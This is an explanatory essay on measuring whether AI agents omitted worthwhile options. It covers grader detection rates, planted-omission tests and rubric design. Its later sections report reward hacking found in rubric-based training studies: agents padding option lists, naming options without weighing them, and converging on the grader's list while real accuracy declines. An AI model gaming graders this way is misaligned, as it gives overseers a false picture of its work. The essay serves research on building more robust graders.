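Both scores are too high when the grader's list is incomplete, but they mean different things. A coverage of 75% means the agent considered 75% of all the worthwhile options, including those the grader never thought of, which is false here. A score of 9 "because the agent did not consider a partial launch" means only that the agent missed at least one option, which is true and easy to check. If somebody later points out that the agent also missed the renegotiated date, the score drops to 8 and the first finding is still correct.

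The holistic mark has no fixed relation to the omissions, so it can't go in the table. A mark of 8 might reflect a missing option or a clumsy layout. Holistic marks also tend to bunch together. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a grader that had a list of facts in its prompt still used only four different scores for 198 clinical notes.

Deductions, like estimated coverage, favour agents whose ideas match the grader's. A grader that lists only the obvious responses would deduct three points from an agent that weighed a delay, the substitute part and the renegotiated date, but only one from the original agent. A grader that searches for longer will also find more omissions and give lower scores, so a developer should compare agents only when the same graders have spent the same effort on each.

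One point per omission is arbitrary as well. A better deduction might be what the agent could have expected to gain by weighing the option, minus the cost of weighing it. Suppose the agent's best option was worth 70 out of 100. Investigating the substitute part would have cost 2 points, with a 20% chance of finding an option worth 90. The deduction, on the same 100-point scale, is

$$0.2 \times (90 - 70) - 2 = 2.$$

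A partial launch that was certain to be worth less than 70 would cost the agent nothing.

Graders will rarely have numbers like these, so in practice they would rate each omission as minor or serious. They need a written scale for this. When two models rated the importance of clinical details without one, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models with a written scale reached 0.66. (The second test used a different pair of models and other details, so the scale may not account for all of the improvement.)

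### What "no omission found" is worth

The best single-prompt grader of clinical notes flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. Nobody has measured these rates for options, so take them purely as an illustration. Suppose also that, before grading, there is a 50% chance that the agent missed something. If the grader raises a flag, the probability of an omission becomes

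$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.369}{0.5 \times 0.369 + 0.5 \times 0.062} \approx 86\%.$$

If it raises no flag, the probability that the agent's options were complete becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.938}{0.5 \times 0.938 + 0.5 \times 0.631} \approx 60\%.$$

So a flag is fairly strong evidence, while the lack of one moves the probability of completeness only from 50% to 60%. The starting point matters a great deal:

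| Chance of an omission before grading | Chance of an omission after a flag | Chance of completeness after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 86% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 27% |

The last row may be the most realistic for options, given how incomplete people's lists were in Siebert and Keeney's study. In that row, even an agent that gets no flag has more likely than not missed something.

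A grader's failure to find any omissions is better evidence against many omissions than against one. If the grader had an independent 36.9% chance of noticing each omission, it would flag a case with three of them about 75% of the time. But these chances are often not independent, because a grader that misses one unusual option may miss the others too.

A grader should never report that an agent's options were complete. It could report something like "This grader found no omissions. In tests, it caught 37% of planted omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete records." Readers can then judge how much to trust the result.

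### Measuring the detection rate

To get those two rates for options, a developer can plant omissions in decision records:

1. Take records whose options experts have judged complete.
2. Make a copy of each record and remove one known good option from it. Keep the original as an intact twin.
3. Have someone else confirm that no trace of the option remains and that the copy still reads naturally.
4. Show the grader the copies and the twins one at a time, in random order, without saying which is which.
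5. Work out the detection rate from the copies and the false-alarm rate from the twins. Count separately how often the grader names the option that was missing.

The last count matters because a grader can flag a copy for the wrong reason. A detection rate of 37% measured on 100 pairs could be off by nine or ten points either way, so a handful of records is not enough.

The clinical researchers ran into several difficulties that would probably affect options too. The first was getting complete records to start with. They checked 98 reference notes written by clinicians against the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so they had to repair the notes first. A record of an agent's decision is likely to need similar repair, and even then it will be complete only as far as the experts know. If the grader names a good option that the twin really lacks, someone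 should add it to the record rather than count it as a false alarm.

Removing an item completely was also hard. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. The single-prompt grader flagged 53% of the notes from which a fact had been completely removed, but only 28% of those where a fragment survived. In a decision record, a developer who removes only the paragraph about the renegotiated date might leave the date in a cost table or in an email to the customer. The measured detection rate may then be too low, because the record still shows that the agent considered it.

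Thresholds also have to be reset for real documents. The grader gave a perfect 10 to at least 90% of the clean test notes, but to only 56% of the real notes from commercial products in which reviewers had found nothing wrong. Flagging every note that scored below 10 therefore worked in the test, but it would flag 44% of these real notes.

With options, it is also hard to choose what to remove. If the developer removes air freight, almost any grader will notice. Agents are more likely to omit something like the renegotiated date, so a test that mostly removes obvious options will overstate how many real omissions the grader catches. It's better to remove options in proportion to how often agents miss them. The developer still can't test for options that nobody has thought of, so the measured rate doesn't cover them.

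Records with known omissions could also be used to train graders. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *RGDT-Bench*, using decisions that follow written rules, such as whether a contract clause applies. On average, 40% of the correct answers they could assess had incomplete justifications, meaning they left out or got wrong some of the required grounds. They measured how often an evaluator scored a complete justification above an incomplete one when both answers were correct. The best of 18 existing evaluators did so 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on completeness labels reached 69%, compared with 59% for the same model trained on whether answers were correct. That is a real gain, but the rules in this task specify what a justification needs, and no document specifies which options an agent should have considered.

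### Padding the list

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training uses the score as a reward, making higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A flaw in the score matters much more here than in a one-off test, because the agent gets thousands of chances to find it.

The easiest way for an agent to raise its coverage is to list more options. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in a small model trained to answer medical questions, with a reward for the share of a rubric's criteria that each answer covered. After training, the answers covered more criteria but were longer and contained more errors and unnecessary material. A judge that did not see the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time.

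The researchers then added precision to the reward, measured as the share of an answer's sentences that were both correct and necessary. Each criterion was worth one point of credit, split among the sentences that addressed it, so three sentences making the same point got a third each. The reward combined precision with coverage in a weighted F1 score. Coverage stayed about the same, answers were less than half as long, and the trained model now won 68.0% of the comparisons.

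The same idea works for options. An agent that lists 12 responses to the late component, including all six good ones, has full coverage but 50% precision. An agent that lists only three of the good ones has 50% coverage and full precision. Both agents get an F1 score of 0.67, so padding the list no longer earns a higher score.

But this remedy can make another problem worse. Ryu and colleagues' method counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. If a grader similarly treated every option outside its own list as padding, an agent would lose points for thinking of using the older product's stock. To avoid this, the grader would still have to judge each unfamiliar option on its merits. That judgment is also the method's weak point, since Ryu and colleagues found that candidate graders agreed less with stronger models about what was necessary than about what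 was correct.

Deducting points for omissions doesn't prevent padding. An agent that lists every option it can think of leaves the grader with no omissions to name, so the agent also has to lose points for weak options.

A better grader isn't enough to solve this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with both a weak and a strong grader. Even when the strong grader was used for training, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split on medical questions. When the reward added up separate criteria, coverage rose, but scores on physician-written criteria fell below the untrained model's.

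### Naming options without weighing them

An agent can also learn to write "We considered a partial launch, a substitute part and a new delivery date, but air freight is best." A grader that checks only whether each option appears would give this sentence full credit, even though it doesn't weigh any of the three alternatives.

Graders seem to give credit easily, even for general remarks that don't meet the criterion. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 responses that graders had credited with meeting a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion was that the model should ask where a patient lives, and the grader gave credit to a response that only mentioned that medical guidelines vary by region.

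Training makes such mistakes more common. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that their medical model had newly learned to meet, according to GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes included accepting part of a list as the whole, treating something implied as stated, and accepting a remark on the right topic instead of the specific point.

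Fan and Yoon's remedy is to give each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. They then use the lowest score. A grader of options could similarly give credit for the partial launch only if the agent used facts from the case file to estimate what the launch would cost or gain, and gave a reason for rejecting it.

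They also train on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, which would work well for options too. A developer could make two versions of the launch file, one where the main customer is relaxed about dates and one where the customer would cancel over a delay. An agent that weighs renegotiation should reach different conclusions about it in the two versions, while an agent that has only learned to mention it in passing will probably write the same sentence in both.

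### Converging on the grader's list

Suppose the grader knows four responses: a delay, air freight, a second supplier and a partial launch. An agent trained on its scores will learn to weigh those four and get full marks. This raises the original agent's true coverage from 50% to 67%, but the agent has no reason to go further. An agent that used to consider the substitute part and the renegotiated date gets no reward for them, and may drop them to save effort.

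Models trained with an incomplete answer key may not converge quickly on the answers it contains. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* trained models with keys that left out many correct answers. The paper predicted that the models would stop giving the omitted answers and that the range of their correct answers would narrow compared with training on a fuller key. Neither happened, although each run was a single short pass through the data. It is still reasonable to expect convergence with longer training.

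### The cost of an incomplete answer key

The same experiment measured how much a flawed key lowers accuracy. In one task, a small model read a definition and had to give one word with that meaning. In the other, it had to give a whole number that fitted a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5. The model got a reward if its answer was in the key. For each task, the researchers compared training on a key written by a larger model with training on a reference key, keeping everything else the same. They repeated each comparison six times.

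| | Word meanings | Number rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers included in the model-written key | 51% | 93% |
| Accuracy before training | 56.7% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the model-written key | 72.6% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy after training on the reference key | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Cost of using the model-written key | 18.5 points | 1.9 points |

The model-written key did worse than the reference key in all six comparisons on both tasks. The gap was much smaller for number rules, mainly because the model-written key was much better there. A computer can work out every number that fits a rule, so the reference key for that task was complete and the 1.9-point gap is a real loss of accuracy.

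The 18.5-point loss is harder to interpret. The researchers used WordNet both as the reference key for word meanings and to measure accuracy. The model trained with the key learned from the same list that later scored it, while the other model could lose marks for a correct word that WordNet leaves out. The real loss is therefore probably smaller. The models also started with much lower accuracy on word meanings, so a good key could help them more.

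Wrong entries in the key seem to have done more harm than missing ones. After training on the model-written key, about 12% of the model's correct answers went unrewarded, while 18% of its rewarded answers were wrong. Both figures again depend on WordNet. Omissions did limited harm because the model needed only one correct word and could learn one that was in the key. An agent that has to cover a whole set of options can't avoid the gaps this way, so omissions should matter more for it.

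Training with the same flawed key also hurt a stronger, 72-billion-parameter model, which fell from 74.0% to 70.1%. Training with the reference key raised it to 96.6%. Nothing in the training process would have revealed the decline, because the reward came from the flawed key.

### Rubrics that change during training

Several recent methods revise the rubric while the agent trains on it. Their usefulness for judging omitted options depends mainly on whether they can add options the grader lacked.

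*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. At each step, a model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current version of the agent and one from an earlier version. It turns the differences into new criteria, about eight of which remain after duplicates are removed. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. If the agent suggested using the older product's stock in one attempt at the launch problem, the model could turn that suggestion into a criterion, which would give the agent a reason to consider it in every later attempt.

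However, the instructions tell the model not to use its own knowledge to add criteria that neither response supports. This keeps it from inventing requirements, but it means an option can enter the rubric only if some attempt has proposed it. With thousands of attempts, even a rare idea may turn up. This is probably most likely early on, before training has made the attempts more alike. Comparing against the original agent helps keep its ideas available for the rubric.

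*RARE* (2026) also works from the agent's current attempts, but it keeps the number of criteria fixed. It replaces saturated criteria, which no longer help to tell the attempts apart, with checks on the differences that remain. If every attempt already weighed air freight, it might replace a criterion about air freight with one about the substitute part. The agent may then stop weighing air freight, because it is no longer rewarded for doing so. *AMARIS* (2026) partly guards against this by keeping a fixed set of criteria alongside the changing ones. It also merges near-duplicate criteria, which would stop an agent from getting credit twice for the same option.

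Other methods are less likely to add an option. Fan and Yoon reword criteria to make them harder to satisfy with empty remarks, but deliberately leave the requirements unchanged. Motwani and colleagues add a new criterion every 100 steps, but take it from a list written in advance. Their model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas training on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. In *RubricOpt* (2026), the model in training proposes changes based on its own failures on a benchmark, so these would reveal a missing option only if the benchmark already tested for it.

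None of these methods can supply an option that is missing from every attempt, rubric and benchmark, so a developer needs new ideas from people or different models. Each new option, whatever its source, should pass the same separate check as a named omission before it earns any reward. Otherwise, the agent will learn to propose whatever the rubric-writing model rates highly.

It would also help to keep some experts' option lists out of training and regularly measure coverage against them, because a developer who watches only the reward may keep training after the model has started to get worse. With the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the medical model's reward kept rising through training, but its score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.
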